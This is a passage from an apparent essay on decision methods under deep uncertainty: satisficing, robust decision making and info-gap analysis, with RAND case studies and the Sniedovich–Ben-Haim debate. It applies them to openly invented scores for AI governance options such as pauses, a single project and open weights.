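The 2003 RAND report defends regret because decision makers want strategies that will not look foolish later beside the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad give this reason much less weight than the spoiler problem. They also argue separately for a fixed threshold when the aim is to avoid catastrophe. Suppose a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable, and people discovered that nothing could have prevented it. There would be no regret in the technical sense, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe. Whether an outcome is catastrophic therefore seems to depend on how bad it is, not on how it compares with what else was possible.

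This seems right as an account of catastrophe, but it is less clearly a reason to choose options by a fixed mark. In the hopeless scenario described earlier, where a dangerous AI system has already escaped, every option scores between 5 and 8, so a fixed mark of 30 correctly classes every result as unacceptable. The strict form would then reject every option because of a scenario that none of them can improve. Under the counting form, the scenario has no effect because every option fails in it.

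Mogensen and Thorstad do not claim to have shown that approval voting is the best method available. They regard the strongest obstacle to their defense of satisficing as the possibility that other methods might do better than both approval and plurality voting without needing a pass mark. They also mention supporters' claim that approval voting more often elects a candidate who would beat every rival in a two-way vote. This advantage does not help a committee whose three members each count only one definition, because their votes on the worked example form a cycle and no such candidate exists.

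### Where a fixed mark could come from

The argument about catastrophe is a reason to set the mark at the point where a result becomes catastrophic. This is difficult in the worked example because each score combines the probability of bad outcomes with their severity. An option that passes under the extinction definition could still leave a real chance that everyone dies. The mark therefore has to represent a tolerable level of risk, and people who agree on what counts as a catastrophe may disagree about how much risk of it to accept.

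Outside standards might help define an acceptable result. For extinction, a government could compare the risk with the level it accepts from pandemics or nuclear weapons, though it may never have chosen that level deliberately. For permanent disempowerment, it could ask whether voters would keep a practical way to reverse the arrangement. A standard for curtailed potential is harder to set, because most people would probably be satisfied with a common-sense utopia that, on MacAskill's illustrative figures, might achieve only a tenth of what was possible.

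Decision makers can also choose their minimum acceptable results by experiment. *Decision support for sustainable forest harvest planning using multi-scenario multiobjective robust optimization* (2024) describes a method that reports the share of scenarios in which each plan reaches a minimum set by the user. (The paper calls this the domain criterion and credits Starr, although Starr's rule counts the scenarios in which a plan is best.) Users can raise or lower the minimum, see which plans still meet it, and learn what is feasible. This suits a planner with one set of goals, but in a dispute over AI policy, whoever controls the analysis could adjust the minimum until it favored the option they prefer.

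A government could prevent this by fixing the marks before anyone sees the scores, but it would have to agree on them first. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* notes that an individual may settle on an acceptable level fairly easily, while a diverse group may struggle to agree even on which goods to include. To get around this, the government could let the people who hold each definition set their own mark. Or it could publish the results for a range of marks, as in the first table, so readers can see that the single project depends on a mark of 35 or less.

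### Whether counting brings probabilities back

Mogensen and Thorstad worry most that their own proposal may rely on the probabilities it was supposed to avoid. Saying that more of the committee approves of one option than another requires a measure of how large each part of the committee is. That measure looks like a second-order probability, meaning a probability that a given probability assignment is the right one.

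Savage argued that second-order probabilities reduce to ordinary ones. Suppose a person thinks the correct probability of some event is equally likely to be 10% or 50%. The person's probability for the event should then be 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30%. Anyone with precise second-order probabilities would therefore also have precise first-order ones, and could simply maximize expected value. The philosophers Brian Skyrms and Nils-Eric Sahlin replied that the spread of the second-order probabilities might carry information that the average leaves out. Mogensen and Thorstad answer that this does not help here, since the person would still be committed to the 30%.

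Mogensen and Thorstad's own reply is that a measure on the committee need not be a probability. Probabilities apply to a set of possibilities of which exactly one is true. The philosopher James Joyce defends the view that weak evidence can make it right to have an imprecise opinion, which the whole committee represents. No single member is then the correct one, so it makes no sense to assign second-order probabilities to the members. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how many people this will persuade. They note that researchers on deep uncertainty often call probabilities "unknown", which suggests that a correct assignment exists.

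The reply is weaker when the cases are states of the world, as they usually are when RAND's analysts apply the method. Exactly one state is true, so the states do form a set of possibilities in the required sense. Counting the states in which an option gives an acceptable result also has the same effect as giving every state equal probability. If an acceptable result is worth 1 and an unacceptable one 0, an option that is acceptable in k of n states has an expected value of k/n, so the option with the highest count also has the highest expected value. Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta recognized this equivalence for their own measure of robustness in 1972.

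Mogensen and Thorstad do not discuss definitions of catastrophe. How well their reply works for definitions depends on whether there is a correct one. Someone who believes there is, but is unsure which, faces a set of possibilities just like the states, so counting definitions amounts to giving each an equal chance of being right. Many people instead think that a definition of catastrophe expresses what someone cares about and that none is uniquely correct. For them the reply works better than it does for states, because they aren't counting possibilities about which definition is true.

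Even then, the counting form gives weights to the definitions. At a pass mark of 60, both the pause and open weights pass under permanent disempowerment. The pause also passes under extinction, and open weights under curtailed potential. The choice between them therefore depends on whether extinction or curtailed potential counts for more, and the ordinary count produces a tie by weighting them equally. Starr's criterion has the same problem, though it is harder to see. If curtailed potential is listed twice and every weighting of the resulting four columns counts equally, its average weight rises from a third to a half. Open weights then rank first, doing best under 37% of weightings, followed by continuing as now with 35%. The pause falls from first place to third with 28%.

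If the weights are not probabilities, they have to be defended as fair, but counting definitions, like minimax regret, ignores how many people hold each one. Counting also lets people manipulate the result, a problem Mogensen and Thorstad could ignore because probability assignments, unlike people, have no stake in the outcome. Suppose the people who hold each definition set its pass mark, and all three groups begin at 60. Those who fear permanent disempowerment could raise their mark to 61, so that the pause fails under their definition and open weights win outright. Those who care about curtailed potential could instead raise theirs to 70, hoping to get continuing as now. But open weights would then lose a pass, and the pause would win, although it is the worst of the four options by their own standard.

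## Robust decision making: testing options against many futures

Maximin, minimax regret and satisficing are rules for choosing from a fixed list of options. If every option on the list has a serious fault, someone using these rules can only decide which fault to accept. In robust decision making (RDM), the analyst runs each option through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, finds out where it fails, uses those failures to design a better option, and tests again.

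RDM grew out of an argument at RAND in the 1980s about computer models of combat. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982 and a British task force set sail, skeptics at RAND challenged the modelers to predict the war. Everyone knew which forces each side had, and there was time to run the models. The modelers declined, saying their models offered insight, not predictions. The skeptics doubted that insight from a model with untrustworthy predictions was worth much. RDM's developers later decided the skeptics had set the wrong test, because a model that can't predict a war may still help a commander choose forces that would cope with many wars.

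Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe a cycle of four steps:

1. Decision makers and analysts list the uncertainties they can't control, the options, the relationships that connect both to results, and the measures of success.
2. A computer model simulates each option in many futures, each with a different set of assumptions.
3. The analysts search the results for the conditions under which an option fails.
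4. The decision makers weigh the options against each other. They then either settle on one or go back to the first step with a revised option.

In RDM, analysts start with an option and look for the conditions under which it would fail, whereas in conventional analysis they start with a prediction and choose the option that suits it best. The earlier calculation that the long pause beats open weights only if extinction has a weight above 0.32 similarly worked backwards from the options, but to a condition about values instead of facts.

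The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in Southern California, used the method to check its 2005 plan for meeting demand up to 2030. The plan relied on 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, and made no allowance for climate change. RAND tested it in 200 simulated futures. The agency counted the plan as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the best estimate, which happened in about 120 of the futures.

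### Finding the conditions for failure

To learn which conditions to worry about, a water manager needs to know what the 120 failures have in common. Scenario discovery is a statistical search for a short description that fits most of the failures and few of the successes. For the water plan, the analysts considered six uncertain factors and found that three of them caused trouble, but only in combination. The plan tended to fail when precipitation fell by at least 10%, the amount of water soaking into the region's aquifers fell by at least 3%, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. Otherwise the plan should work reasonably well.

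Analysts judge a description by two measures:

- Coverage = failures that fit the description ÷ all failures
- Density = failures that fit the description ÷ all futures that fit the description

Suppose an analyst simulates the long pause in 1,000 futures and the pause falls short under curtailed potential in 400 of them. These numbers are invented, like the scores in the worked example.

| Description | Futures that fit | Failures among them | Coverage | Density |
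|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions outlast the danger | 450 | 360 | 90% | 80% |
| Restrictions outlast the danger and also block medical uses of AI | 300 | 285 | 71% | 95% |

The longer description is a more reliable sign of failure, but it misses more than a quarter of the failures. Adding conditions usually raises density but lowers coverage, and it also makes the description harder to remember and use.

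Neither measure is a probability, because the analyst chose which futures to simulate. A density of 80% means that the option failed in 80% of the simulated futures that fit the description. Nor do 120 failures in 200 futures give the water plan a 60% chance of failing. The analysts could have raised the count by including more dry futures, without learning anything about the climate. Counting futures therefore has the same weakness as counting definitions of catastrophe. The conditions for failure are more informative than the count, because people who disagree about how likely a drought is can still agree that the plan would fail in one.

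The agency then considered a revision to the plan in which it would start with the same investments but compare projected supply and demand every five years, and take further action if the gap grew too large. That cut the number of failures from about 120 to about 30. The agency eventually combined these reviews with more recycling and more storage of water from wet years, which left 25 failures. A larger package would have removed nearly all of them but been harder to carry out.

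### Testing carbon taxes and subsidies

Economists often prefer a carbon tax to subsidies for clean technology, because a tax charges polluters for the damage they do and leaves them to find the cheapest way to reduce it. Subsidies are more popular, but they have a mixed record. Robalino and Lempert (2000), in *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, asked when a government should add a subsidy to a tax. They compared three policies:

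- **Tax only:** The tax starts at $100 per ton of carbon and rises by 5% a year. It goes back to $100 if the world economy starts to shrink, and the government also adjusts it if it exceeds the damage from emissions.
- **Subsidy only:** The subsidy starts at 40% of the cost of low-emission technology. It ends permanently once that technology has more than half the market, or if it has not reached a fifth of the market after 15 years.
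- **Combined:** The government uses both.

They tested these policies in an agent-based model, which simulates many separate decision makers and adds up the results. Each producer chose an energy technology with high, medium or low emissions. Producers were unsure how well a new technology would suit them, but they could learn from others who had used it. Its price might also fall as more producers adopted it. Producers differed in how they weighed cost against performance and in how much they disliked risk.

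The model had more than 40 parameters, and nobody could defend precise values or probabilities for many of them, so Robalino and Lempert searched for combinations of values that fitted what they knew. Each combination had to reproduce energy use, emissions and the technologies' market shares in 1995, and it could not let a new technology grow from 1% to 50% of the market in less than 20 years. They found 1,611 combinations. Although all fitted the same evidence, their projections of annual carbon emissions during the 21st century ranged from about 1 billion tons to more than 30 billion.

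A statistical analysis of these combinations helped identify four parameters that strongly affected how widely producers would use low-emission technology in 2045. These were how far the technology's price fell with use, how quickly producers learned from each other, how varied their preferences were, and how much they disliked risk. Robalino and Lempert added a fifth, the damage from climate change, and varied these five while keeping the other parameters at their average values. For each combination of values, they calculated each policy's regret, measured in world economic output from 1995 to 2045.

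The tax alone did best when producers had similar preferences, learned little from each other and saw little fall in prices as use increased. When these effects were larger, the combined policy generally did better, because the subsidy led the keenest producers to adopt the new technology early, which lowered its price and gave others evidence that it worked. The subsidy alone was never viable. Choosing the combined policy where the tax alone was better led to fairly small regret, less than choosing the tax alone where the combined policy was better.

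Robalino and Lempert then worked back to the beliefs that would justify each choice. A government should prefer the combined policy if it thinks there is at least about a one-in-three chance that the benefits of early adoption are important. Someone who rejects precise probabilities may still be able to say whether the chance is above a third.

These results came from varying only five parameters, so Robalino and Lempert also searched about 5,000 combinations across the full range for exceptions. They found that the tax alone could also be the better policy if producers learned nothing from each other, if they learned little and had identical preferences, or if energy costs had no effect on economic growth. In some other cases, usually where producers could switch technologies cheaply, the results varied too much by chance to show which policy was better.

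The search is stronger evidence that the conclusion holds in the model than that it holds in the real economy. Robalino and Lempert acknowledge that their simulated producers learned by consulting others at random, which is almost certainly an unrealistic account of how businesses share information. They also ranked the policies only by economic output. Someone who cared more about which countries bore the damage might have ranked them differently in the same futures.

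### Buying weapons for unknown wars

Military planners have to buy weapons years before they know which wars they will fight. In *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016) applied RDM to the mix of air-launched munitions that the US Department of Defense should stock. They put a fast model that assigns weapons to targets inside a program that generated many thousands of plausible 20-year sequences of military campaigns, then tested different stocks of weapons against these sequences.

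The team found a strategy that was robust across a wide range of futures. Its success depended on the mix of weapons and on the rules for replacing them after each campaign. Testing only the initial purchase would not have shown the effect of these rules, because two planners could start with identical stocks and end up in very different positions if one replaced whatever the last war had used up while the other prepared for a different kind of war.

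The study was a proof of concept. It showed that analysts could apply RDM to the problem and suggested how the department might fit the method into its existing planning, but it did not show that the department bought better weapons as a result.

The water, climate and munitions studies all tested rules for what to do later, as well as what to do first. RDM analysts call such a plan an adaptive strategy, which sets out the first actions, the signs to watch for and the response to each. Adaptive strategies often do well in these tests because they don't have to suit every future from the start. But they depend on someone noticing the signs and following the rules, which is easier to program into a model than to guarantee in a government.

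### Whether RDM improves decisions

Much of the evidence for RDM comes from case studies by the people who did the analysis. Lempert and colleagues report that RDM helped the water agency build support for its revised plan, even among people doubtful about climate change. They also describe a 2007 analysis for the US Congress, which was deciding whether to renew a law under which the government covers insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money, assuming that if the law lapsed, a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack.

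RAND varied that assumption along with 16 others and ran the model thousands of times. The two factors that mattered most were the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses that Congress would pay. Renewing the law, as Congress did, would save taxpayers money if Congress paid almost any share of those uninsured losses.

This is a good example of what RDM can find, because one questionable assumption had determined the official answer. But Congress might have renewed the law without the analysis, and the renewal does not show that renewing it was a good decision. The water agency's experience is also only partial evidence of success, because the drop from 120 failures to 25 happened in a model and the agency will face only one future.

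RDM's developers argue that people are more willing to consider uncomfortable or unexpected futures when an analyst presents them as possibilities instead of ranking them by probability, and they cite a laboratory study by Gong and colleagues (2017) as support. This would be useful because planners often ignore futures in which their own plan fails.

Such experiments can measure what people notice, what they choose and how confident they feel, but not whether considering more futures leads to better results decades later. Someone who considers many futures could also make a worse choice by giving too much attention to implausible ones. Volunteers in a laboratory have less at stake than officials whose careers depend on a policy, and an official may find reasons to ignore an unwelcome result however well an analyst presents it.

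Researchers could in principle test RDM in water planning by comparing shortages at many similar agencies, some that use it and some that don't. They could not do this for a worldwide pause in AI development, because there is only one world to observe. RDM's developers agree that the method needs much more evaluation. They also don't yet know under what conditions the cycle of testing and revision leads to the same answer regardless of how people first frame the problem.

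### Giving the long pause an end date

In the worked example, the long pause does badly only under curtailed potential, where it scores 30. Suppose scenario discovery shows, as in the invented results above, that this happens in futures where the restrictions outlast the danger. The analyst can then look for what RAND planners call a load-bearing assumption, one that would make the plan fail if it were wrong. For the long pause, the assumption is that someone will end it when it is no longer needed.

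Governments could protect a plan against the failure of such an assumption in several ways. They could make the failure less likely by writing an end date into the law. They could keep research teams and testing facilities in place so that development is easier to restart. They could also agree in advance on what evidence would justify ending the pause early, such as tests showing that developers can reliably control their strongest existing systems.

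The revised option is a time-limited pause, in which all the leading developers stop for a fixed period. The pause ends on the review date unless governments decide to renew it after examining published evidence. Suppose this option scores 65 under extinction, 65 under permanent disempowerment and 55 under curtailed potential.

| Option | Extinction | Permanent disempowerment | Curtailed potential | Lowest score | Largest regret |
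|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-limited pause | 65 | 65 | 55 | 55 | 25 |
| Long pause | 85 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 45 |
| Single project | 65 | 35 | 40 | 35 | 55 |
| Continue as now | 25 | 45 | 75 | 25 | 60 |
| Open weights | 20 | 90 | 60 | 20 | 65 |

The time-limited pause wins under both maximin and minimax regret, and it is the only option that reaches a pass mark of 55 under every definition. It also dominates the single project, with an equal score under extinction and a higher score under every other definition. Adding the pause to the list doesn't change any other option's regret, because it doesn't beat the previous best score under any definition.

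The time-limited pause's advantage also depends less on the exchange rate between definitions. Minimax regret chose the long pause only if a point of curtailed potential counted for less than about 1.22 points elsewhere, but it chooses the time-limited pause as long as the rate is below 3. At the eightfold rate implied by MacAskill's illustrative figures, it would still choose to continue as now.

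Yet the time-limited pause is not the best option under any single definition. The committee of three, in which each member counts only one definition, would still vote in a cycle, preferring the time-limited pause to continuing as now, continuing as now to open weights, and open weights to the time-limited pause. Someone who puts most weight on extinction would still choose the long pause.

More importantly, all of this depends on assumed scores for a policy that nobody has tried. The score of 65 under permanent disempowerment is especially doubtful. It is higher than both the long pause's 60 and the 45 for continuing as now, so a simple mix of the two couldn't produce it. The review would have to add some protection, perhaps by forcing officials to ask a legislature for renewed powers. But officials who controlled the review could also use it to let a favored company restart first.

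The score of 55 under curtailed potential assumes that governments respect the end date. When the analyst split this column earlier, the long pause scored 50 if restrictions lapsed and 10 if they persisted. If restrictions tend to persist whatever the law says, both pauses might score 10. Each would then have a lowest score of 10 and a largest regret of 65. If the scores of the other three options stayed the same, both maximin and minimax regret would choose the single project, with a lowest score of 35 and a largest regret of 55.

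The time-limited pause could also fail by ending too soon. If developers restarted before safety research had made much progress, its score under extinction might be close to the 25 for continuing as now. The analyst would have to test the revised option against both kinds of failure, and perhaps revise it again. An option designed to fix the faults in one table will usually do well in that table, so the next test should include futures that were not used to design it. Robalino and Lempert's search for exceptions served a similar purpose.

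### What an RDM study of AI policy would need

A study of AI pauses could start with the same four lists as any other RDM study.

| List | Possible entries |
|---|---|
| Uncertainties | How fast AI improves, how much safety research gains from extra time, how many developers cheat, whether restrictions outlast their purpose |
| Options | Different lengths of pause, different systems covered, different inspections and rules for renewal |
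| Relationships | How cheating by one developer affects the others, how automation changes people's political influence |
| Measures of success | A score under each definition of catastrophe |

Computing need not be the main difficulty. Five uncertainties at five levels each would give 3,125 futures. Testing five options in each future would take 15,625 runs, and scoring each run under three definitions would give 46,875 results. An ordinary computer could do this if the model were simple.

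The relationships would be much harder. Hydrologists have measured how rain reaches aquifers, and Robalino and Lempert could reject any version of their model that did not fit the data on energy use. Analysts could similarly reject any model of AI development that did not reproduce recent growth in spending and computing power. But there is no past case of human extinction or permanent disempowerment to check the model against, so the data would leave some of the most important relationships almost unconstrained. Every option might then fail in some plausible future. The study could still show how the assumptions under which one option fails differ from those under which another fails.

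Measuring success would also be difficult, because people disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. The water agency's supporters and critics could argue about the climate while using the same standard for an unacceptable cost. Without a common standard, the analyst would need to carry out scenario discovery separately for each definition of catastrophe, and might find that a change that removes failures under one definition adds failures under another. RDM could make that conflict easier to see, but would not provide a way to resolve it.

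Such a study would also take time. *Air Force Capability Development Planning* (Leftwich, Knopman and colleagues, 2019) estimates that a qualitative analysis for the US Air Force could take 8 to 12 months if the problem is suitably limited. It adds that participants should be willing to revise the list of options, uncertainties and measures repeatedly. AI policy involves more groups with less in common, and the technology might change considerably before the study was finished.

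*Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, an Effective Altruism Forum series that introduces the methods to AI governance researchers, nevertheless suggests building such a model. The model would be agent-based and represent governments, companies, civil society groups and users. A computer would search for combinations of policies that cannot be improved on one goal without doing worse on another, then test them in tens of thousands of futures. The series sketches how this might work for fairness in AI and for existential risk, but calls the sketches rough and preliminary.

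A separate proposal from 2026 is to build an open-source model that think tanks could adapt, possibly with help from a specialist consultancy. The model would be used for exploratory modeling, the part of RDM that runs a model under many assumptions without claiming that any of them is correct. A think tank could test its plans against thousands of combinations of events, such as a blockade of Taiwan together with a change of government in Washington, instead of preparing for a few likely events. According to the proposal, think tanks that used the same model might all make the same mistake. Companies could also use an open-source version to anticipate what the think tanks would do.

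The danger of shared mistakes is a reason to build several models. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues more broadly for using multiple models, learning over time and involving the people a decision affects. He thinks relying on predictions can undermine trust and worsen decisions when experts are sure to be surprised. For AI, one model might assume that capabilities improve gradually, and another that AI systems rapidly speed up their own development. A policy that did well in both would have stronger support than one that did well in thousands of versions of the same model.

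There seems to be no published RDM study of a pause, open weights or a single project. The 2026 proposal says its author knew of nobody doing computational exploratory modeling for AI governance. RAND's game-theoretic model of two rival states and Jackson's four scenarios explore some of the relevant uncertainties, but neither puts a broad set of AI policies through the full cycle of testing and revision.

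If someone does build a model, its adaptive strategies will need signs that people can observe in time to respond. The 2026 proposal points out that governments and companies often have reasons to keep such information secret until the last moment. The time-limited pause avoids part of this problem because everyone can see when the review date arrives. But if developers can hide their test results, reviewers may lack the evidence to decide whether to renew the pause.

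## Info-gap analysis: how wrong the estimates may be

The time-limited pause wins in the worked example only if the scores are roughly right. With info-gap analysis, an analyst compares options by how much error in the estimates each can tolerate. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed the method for people who have a best estimate but can't say how wrong it may be.

The analyst needs three things:

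- **A system model**, which gives the result of each option under any set of assumptions.
- **A performance requirement**, which is the lowest result the decision maker will accept.
- **An uncertainty model**, which is a family of nested sets around the best estimate. The smallest set contains only the estimate itself, and each larger set allows bigger errors.

An option's robustness is the largest error it can bear while still meeting the requirement. Let û be the best estimate, U(h, û) the set of possibilities within an error of size h, and R(c, u) the result of option c if the truth is u. For a required result r,

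robustness(c, r) = max { h ≥ 0 : R(c, u) ≥ r for every u in U(h, û) }

The analyst doesn't need to know how large the error really is. The calculation gives the size at which each option would first fail.

### Two robustness curves that cross

In the worked example, the uncertain estimates are the scores. Suppose one unit of error could lower the single project's scores by up to 5 points in each column, and the time-limited pause's scores by up to 20, 20 and 15 points. These rates are invented, like the scores. The pause's scores might fall further because the pause relies on every leading developer complying and on governments respecting the review date, while the single project's low scores already allow for many things going wrong.

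If an option must reach the same score r under every definition, and e(c, s) is the number of points it could lose per unit of error, the formula becomes

robustness(c, r) = min over s of [ (w(c, s) − r) ÷ e(c, s) ]

With a required score of 30, the single project exceeds the requirement by 35 points under extinction, 5 under permanent disempowerment and 10 under curtailed potential. At 5 points per unit, these margins allow errors of 7, 1 and 2 units. Its robustness is the smallest of these, 1 unit, because the project fails if its score falls below 30 in any column. The pause's margins allow errors of 1.75, 1.75 and 1.67 units, so its robustness is 1.67.

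| Required score | Single project | Time-limited pause |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0 | 1.33 |
| 30 | 1.0 | 1.67 |
| 25 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 2.25 |
| 15 | 4.0 | 2.5 |

The two robustness curves would cross at a required score of 25. A government that needs more than 25 should prefer the pause, and one that would settle for less should prefer the single project. The pause dominates the single project on the best estimates, but someone who thinks the pause's scores could be badly wrong may still reasonably choose the single project, whose scores are lower but steadier.

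In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, Ben-Haim (2012) calls this change a preference reversal and discusses it as part of an "innovation dilemma", in which a new technology looks better than the existing one but is much more uncertain. People should keep the existing technology if it reliably delivers what they need and switch if it clearly doesn't. No general advice, such as always trying to improve, works in both cases.

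Military planners face similar choices, and *Dealing with uncertainty in strategic decision-making* (Ben-Haim, 2015), published in the US Army War College's quarterly *Parameters*, recommends the method to them. Planners would first identify their critical goals, the outcomes without which the result would be unacceptable, and then choose the decision that achieves those goals over the widest range of surprises. They might therefore reject the plan with the best predicted outcome if a small surprise would make it fail and a plan with a worse predicted outcome would still achieve the critical goals after a large surprise.

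Part of the case for planning this way is that people change their behavior when they learn something new. Ben-Haim argues that no model built on past behavior can fully predict what people will do, because nobody can know today what an opponent will discover tomorrow. The same reasoning applies to AI companies that learn of a rival's breakthrough during a pause.

The reversal in the worked example depends on the rates of error as well as the requirement. If the pause's scores fell only half as fast, the curves would cross at 5 instead of 25, and almost any government would prefer the pause. An analyst can't defend the crossing point without defending the ratio between the two options' rates.

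### Opportuneness

Errors can also be favorable. Opportuneness is the smallest error at which a much better result than expected becomes possible, so a lower number is better. If r* is the hoped-for result,

opportuneness(c, r*) = min { h ≥ 0 : R(c, u) ≥ r* for some u in U(h, û) }

Suppose errors could raise the scores at the same rates as they could lower them, and a government hopes for a score of at least 75 under every definition. The time-limited pause could reach 75 with an error of 1.33 units, while the single project would need an error of 8. The pause is more sensitive to error, which makes it fragile at low requirements but also gives it more chance of scoring better than estimated.

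Ben-Haim suggests using opportuneness to break ties. At a required score of 25 both options have a robustness of 2.0, so the pause would win as the more opportune option. He also thinks it can be worth giving up a little robustness for much better opportunities, although analysts who work on health or technological safety focus mainly on preventing failure. People who fear extinction would probably do the same, since a chance of a wonderful future does little to make up for a greater risk of extinction.

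### Sniedovich's objection

Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher in Melbourne, began a campaign at the end of 2006 against info-gap analysis, which he calls a "voodoo decision theory". One complaint in his *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* is that the method is a simple case of maximin and therefore not new, although Ben-Haim had described it as radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty.

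The mathematics supports him. If the chooser picks an error size h along with an option, the pair's worst score can be set to h when the option meets the requirement everywhere within that error, and to 0 when it fails anywhere. The pair with the highest worst score then contains the most robust option.

Ben-Haim (2010) accepts that maximin can describe any info-gap choice and that the same computing techniques often work for both, but he denies that people using the two rules will always make the same choice. Suppose a government believes the error could be as large as 3 units and needs a score of 30. With an error of 3, the lowest score would be 20 for the single project and 5 for the time-limited pause, so under ordinary maximin the government would choose the project. Neither score reaches 30, however, and under info-gap analysis it would choose the pause, because the pause would deliver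 the required score over a wider range of errors. Sniedovich replies that this comparison uses the wrong version of maximin. He seems to be right about the form of the method, while Ben-Haim seems to be right about how people would use it.

Sniedovich's other, more serious complaint is that info-gap analysis is meant for severe uncertainty, in which the best estimate may be no better than a "wild guess", yet the analyst measures robustness outward from that guess. Sniedovich (2011), in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*, compares the possibilities to the points on a page. If nobody has any idea where on the page the truth lies, putting the estimate in the middle doesn't make the middle more likely. To learn whether a decision is robust, the analyst would have to check the whole page, not just a circle around the estimate. Engineers call the size of such a circle a radius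 of stability and use it to measure how well a system withstands small disturbances.

For example, suppose an unknown quantity could lie anywhere from 0 to 100, and the best estimate is 50. Plan A gives an acceptable result everywhere except between 53 and 55. Plan B gives an acceptable result only between 45 and 55. Plan A has a robustness of 3 and plan B has 5, so the analyst would recommend plan B, although it fails across 90% of the range and plan A fails across 2%. Results beyond an option's first failure, in the region Sniedovich calls a "No Man's Land", don't affect its robustness.

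The worked example has such a region. If restrictions persist whatever the law says, the time-limited pause might score only 10 under curtailed potential, which is 3 units of error below the estimate of 55. An analyst who required a score of 30 would find that the pause can fail at 1.67 units of error, and would have no reason to examine larger errors. If the analyst had started from an estimate of 10 instead of 55, the pause would have failed even with no error, and the single project would have been the most robust option, with a robustness of 1.0.

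### Ben-Haim's reply

Ben-Haim says that Sniedovich misses the point, because the analyst doesn't assume that the estimate is right and, in most applications, the nested sets grow without limit. In his view, the larger an option's robustness, the further from the estimate people can trust it. Someone has to judge how much robustness is enough, as in any analysis of risk.

He also defends starting from an estimate when nobody can name a meaningful worst case. His examples include long-range climate models and the release of a new species into an ecosystem, where experts can't confidently bound their models' errors. Maximin would then have either no definite worst case to use or one so extreme that it rules out every useful option. *Info-gap management of public health Policy for TB with HIV-prevalence*, which applies the method to tuberculosis policy, similarly argues that researchers who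 struggle to describe a typical scenario can hardly describe the worst one.

Ben-Haim adds that the more robust option is often more likely to succeed, even though the analyst never uses probabilities. In the simplest case, a person knows exactly what the familiar option will deliver. If that is enough, the familiar option is certain to succeed; if not, it is certain to fail, so the alternative is at least as likely to succeed. In more complicated cases, the link between robustness and success holds only under certain conditions. Ben-Haim also cites evidence that foraging animals and financial markets favor robust strategies, and argues that competition would have eliminated worse ones. That evidence has little bearing on a worldwide AI policy, which no competition has tested.

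His reply works best where people know how far off their estimates usually are. An engineer with years of test results can tell whether two units of error is a lot, but nobody has a record of forecasts about AI pauses to compare with the 1.67. An analyst who calls 1.67 enough is giving an opinion about how large the error could be, which info-gap analysis assumes is unknown.

Supporters of info-gap analysis can fairly object to the example of plans A and B. Preferring plan A because it works over 98% of the range is a way of counting cases, which brings back Mogensen and Thorstad's worry about hidden probabilities. Info-gap analysis avoids counting by measuring distance from the estimate. But it still needs a reason to treat small errors as more important than large ones, and the obvious reason is that small errors are more likely.

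In a 2009 paper on flood risk that Sniedovich quotes, Hall and Harvey assumed that values become increasingly unlikely as they move away from the estimate. A year later, Hine and Hall assumed that the true value would lie in a cluster of unknown size around the estimate. Sniedovich treats both assumptions as admissions that the original theory does not work. The assumptions give the analyst a reason to start from the estimate, but they also require at least a rough belief about probabilities.

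### Info-gap and RDM on the same climate problem

In *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012) used both info-gap analysis and robust decision making to compare paths for greenhouse gas emissions. The team included people who had worked on each method. In the problem they studied, too much carbon dioxide might trigger the collapse of a major system of Atlantic currents, at great economic cost. Nobody knew the level at which this would happen, though later decision makers might learn more about it.

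Info-gap analysis and RDM led to similar but not identical policy recommendations. Both use many plausible futures and look for strategies whose results depend little on which one occurs. Hall and colleagues found that the methods differ in the order of the analysis, in how they treat gains and losses, and in how they use imprecise information about probabilities. For instance, info-gap analysis has a separate measure for favorable surprises, called opportuneness, whereas RDM analysts often use regret.

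A single climate problem can't show which method leads to better decisions. Sniedovich reviewed a draft of the study and objected to using info-gap analysis at all. The draft compared four strategies under 2,662 combinations of values for the uncertain factors, for a total of 10,648 results. A computer could check every one, so he saw no need to work outward from an estimate. He also could not verify the numbers, because the draft did not give the function that produced them.

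This objection is strong when the list of possibilities is short and complete. An RDM study with a few thousand simulated futures could include one where restrictions persist, and would show the pause's low score in that future whatever the best estimate was. Info-gap analysis is more useful when analysts can't list the possibilities or can test only a few of them.

The draft also claimed that neither method strictly ranks the options and that both only set out trade-offs for decision makers to judge. Sniedovich called this a distortion, because Ben-Haim tells people to choose the most robust option that meets their requirement. The draft's more modest version is easier to defend. A government that saw the robustness curves for the single project and the time-limited pause would learn that its choice depends on whether it needs more than 25, even if it did not simply pick the more robust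 option.

### When the sign of the estimate is in doubt

An analyst can use the same arithmetic to find how much error would change an intervention's sign. On the best estimates, the time-limited pause scores 65 under permanent disempowerment, 20 points more than the 45 for continuing as now. If the 45 is exact and the pause's score could fall by 20 points per unit of error, an error of one unit would remove that advantage. Under extinction the advantage is 40 points, so it would take an error of two units to remove it. Under curtailed potential, the pause is already 20 points worse on the best estimates.

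An intervention that seems only slightly better than nothing may have almost no robustness. If the odds that it does net good really are close to Karnofsky's 51 to 49, even a tiny error in the estimate could reverse its sign.

The calculation is much less useful when people disagree about which sign to start from. Someone who expects officials to abuse the pause's review might score the pause at 25 under permanent disempowerment, which would make it 20 points worse than continuing as now instead of 20 points better. An analyst who started from 65 would report that the benefit survives one unit of error, while one who started from 25 would report no benefit unless the estimate is wrong by more than a unit. Averaging the two scores gives 45, which means no effect, and neither side believes that. The analyst could publish the results from both starting points, but info-gap analysis offers no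 way to choose between them.

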